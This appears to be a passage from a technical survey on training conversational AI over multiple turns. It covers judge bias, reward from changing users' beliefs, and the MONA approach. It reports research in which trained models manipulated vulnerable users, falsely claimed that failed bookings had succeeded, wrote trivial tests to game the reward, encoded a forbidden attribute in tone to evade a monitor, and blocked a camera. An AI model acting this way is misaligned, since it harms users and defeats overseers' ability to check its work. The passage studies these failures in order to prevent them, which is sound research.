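An automated judge may read a conversation accurately and still rate it differently from the person who took part. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.1 rate conversations that the participants had also rated. It rated the agent's human-likeness higher than they did by 55% of the scale, and its overall quality higher by 18%. Comparisons depend only on the difference between two conversations' ratings, so this leniency affects them only if it varies between conversations, for instance because the judge overlooks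 behaviour that irritates people.

τ-bench's rule-based check didn't solve the problem either. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it marked as successes. Known faults in the benchmark may explain some of these disagreements.

### The equilibrium of a mistaken judge

More rounds of self-play can't correct a judge's mistake. Suppose that in 70% of comparisons, students who have since taken a test would choose a tutor who corrects their errors over one who only reassures them. The preference model is given only the lesson, and it picks reassurance 55% of the time. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium is to reassure every student. The same model judges both copies of the tutor, so self-play can't reveal the error. A better algorithm only gets closer to this equilibrium, which the students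 would reject in 70% of comparisons.

The penalty limits the damage. If there are two approaches and the reference policy uses each half the time, the ratio of the first approach's probability to the second's at equilibrium is e^((p − 0.5)/α), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first.

| Penalty strength (α) | Mistaken judge (55% for reassurance): tutor reassures | Accurate judge (70% for correction): tutor corrects |
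|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 88% |
| 1 | 51% | 55% |

At the low values of α in the MTPO experiments (0.01 or less), a judge that prefers the worse behavior slightly more than half the time is enough to make the tutor adopt it almost always. A higher α, which means a stronger penalty, protects the student from a mistaken judge but also prevents the tutor from learning much from an accurate one.

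### Gaining reward by changing the user

Training on the outcome of a conversation credits a response with everything that follows from it, including changes in the user. A model can therefore learn to ask useful questions, but it can also get a higher reward by changing what the user believes or wants.

Suppose students finish a lesson either confident or doubtful. Confident students give it a good rating 90% of the time and doubtful ones 50% of the time, regardless of how much they learned. An opening that leaves half of them confident has a Q-value of 0.70. One that leaves 80% confident has a Q-value of 0.82, even if it teaches them nothing. The algorithm has estimated these values correctly, but the ratings reflect students' confidence rather than their learning.

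In an early experiment, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). After each round, they labelled the top-rated sixteenth of conversations "thumbs up" and the bottom sixteenth "thumbs down", then trained the model on these examples with KTO, a relative of DPO that doesn't need pairs. They chose four situations in which they expected problems.

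| Situation | Model responses | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user describes a harmful habit to a therapist-like chatbot | 1 | To encourage the habit |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | 2 | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| A user asks whether to try something risky | 2 | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks a political question | 1 | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

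The original model rarely behaved this way, but harmful responses appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same happened with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues also varied the share of users who would reward harmful encouragement. The model could read a short description of each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, it learned to give them harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed almost no change, because they average over ordinary requests.

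Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples helped little, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. Removing conversations that another model classified as harmful worked better in some situations. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. The filter often missed this subtler behaviour.

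These results show that reinforcement learning can find and exploit vulnerable users, but not how often it would. The booking tool always failed, and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour. They cite a concurrent experiment by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether their answers were correct, so the problem isn't confined to simulations.

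The experiment is weaker evidence against training over long horizons. In two of the four situations the model gave only one response, so manipulation didn't require several turns. Runs of up to ten steps didn't significantly increase harm, though Williams and colleagues suspect that their training method was too unstable to benefit from the extra steps. The main cause of the manipulation in these experiments was feedback from people whom the model could influence, and single-turn training has the same weakness if it uses such feedback.

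### Training on approval instead of outcomes

Later work isolated the effect of the horizon. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, gave two versions of a model exactly the same feedback and changed only whether rewards from later steps could influence earlier ones. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the response that maximises

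r(x_h, y_h) + the expected rewards from all later steps.

MONA maximises

r(x_h, y_h) + a(x_h, y_h),

where r is the immediate reward and a is an overseer's forecast of how useful the response will be. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what happens next. In the meeting example, an overseer who expects the user's answer to help would approve of a clarifying question, and the assistant would learn to ask it. If the assistant found some odd opening that somehow led users to give better ratings, training would not reinforce it unless the overseer also saw why it was a good idea.

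In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. It received a reward for correct tests in the first step and for passing them in the second. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. Its measured reward was higher than with MONA, but its code did worse on a separate set of thorough tests.

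In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow matched the correct decision only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning almost never triggered the monitor, but it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the rewritten text. For example, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and sceptically for an English one. The MONA version scored about as well as possible without this information, and changing the nationality didn't affect its performance.

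The monitor may not have caused the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the model still encoded it in the tone. They think this is because the model tended not to mention nationality before training.

In the third experiment, an agent pushed boxes into a hole on a simple grid, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both. An agent trained one step at a time, with accurate forecasts, pushed in a single box as intended. When the forecasts were less accurate, the agent had to optimise over more steps to complete the task, but it still succeeded without blocking the camera at a range of horizons.

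MONA prevents only strategies that need several steps. A single response that flatters the user can still win approval, and the model still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer.

### What approval costs

MONA's lower score in the loan task didn't matter, because the reward it missed came from breaking the rules. In other tasks, the missed reward might come from a good strategy that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and an overseer would probably have disapproved of. They don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because it may keep a model from learning such strategies and people can still detect most bad behaviour in current models.

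The Education Dialogue results give a rough idea of how much performance MONA might lose in conversations. The single-turn RLHF teacher trained on Gemini's forecasts was close to MONA because it received no credit for later turns. Both judges preferred the RLHF teacher trained on whole lessons to it. Some of that gap may come from real planning, and some from influencing the student in ways that impressed the judge. The experiment did not check for such influence.

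The choice between single-step approval and outcome feedback therefore depends partly on which mistakes are more likely. Single-step approval relies on judges to foresee later turns, and they may undervalue a clarifying question for the same reason annotators do. Outcome feedback corrects these mistakes, but it also rewards the model for influencing whatever determines the verdict.

### Middle courses

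One compromise, used in the clarifying-question experiment and CollabLLM, is to train on single responses but let the judge see a simulated continuation. This brings back some of the incentive that MONA removes. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan task on decisions by a frozen copy of the model, the agent again learned to hide nationality in the summary, because the frozen copy responded to the summary's tone. A simulated user has the same role in a conversation and could be influenced in the same way.

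Stronger evidence supports judgements made after the consequences are known. In Liang and colleagues' shopping study, far fewer people regretted their decision when the chatbot had learned from simulated hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight is also feedback on outcomes and can encourage multi-step strategies that look good in the end.

The two findings are compatible. A chatbot can lie about a television's resolution, but it can't change what the buyer sees after delivery. The agents that wrote their own tests or blocked the camera could interfere with the measurement. Hindsight is therefore most useful when the model has no control over how the consequences are measured. A student's score on an independent test would meet this condition better than the student's opinion of the lesson. Simulated hindsight also has to predict the consequences correctly, so it depends on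 the simulator as much as any other method here.

Developers could also limit how far ahead the model optimises. Farquhar and colleagues describe a version that counts the rewards from the next few steps and uses the overseer's forecast for the rest. The grid experiment supports this idea, but it is far simpler than a conversation. CollabLLM's short simulations also limit the horizon, but they add no forecast at the end, and they were kept short to save computation rather than to prevent manipulation.

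There is less evidence that a stronger KL penalty would help. Farquhar and colleagues expect such restraints to help in the short term but fail once models find strategies that people can't recognise as harmful. KTO has its own setting for how closely a model must stay to its reference, which Williams and colleagues kept at 0.1 in most runs. Harmful behaviour still emerged, and it is unclear whether a tighter limit would have prevented it.

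Developers who track only the average KL divergence could also miss targeted manipulation. If the model's responses to 2% of users diverge from the reference by 5 and the rest match it, the average is 0.1. The penalty still applies in full to those 2%, because the algorithm weighs gain against divergence at each history separately.

Testing with real people can catch failures that simulated measures miss, as it did in the writing study by Suh and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. To detect manipulation of a small minority, the test would need to include enough vulnerable users. If 2% of users were vulnerable, a study with 283 people, like the writing study, would include only about six of them.
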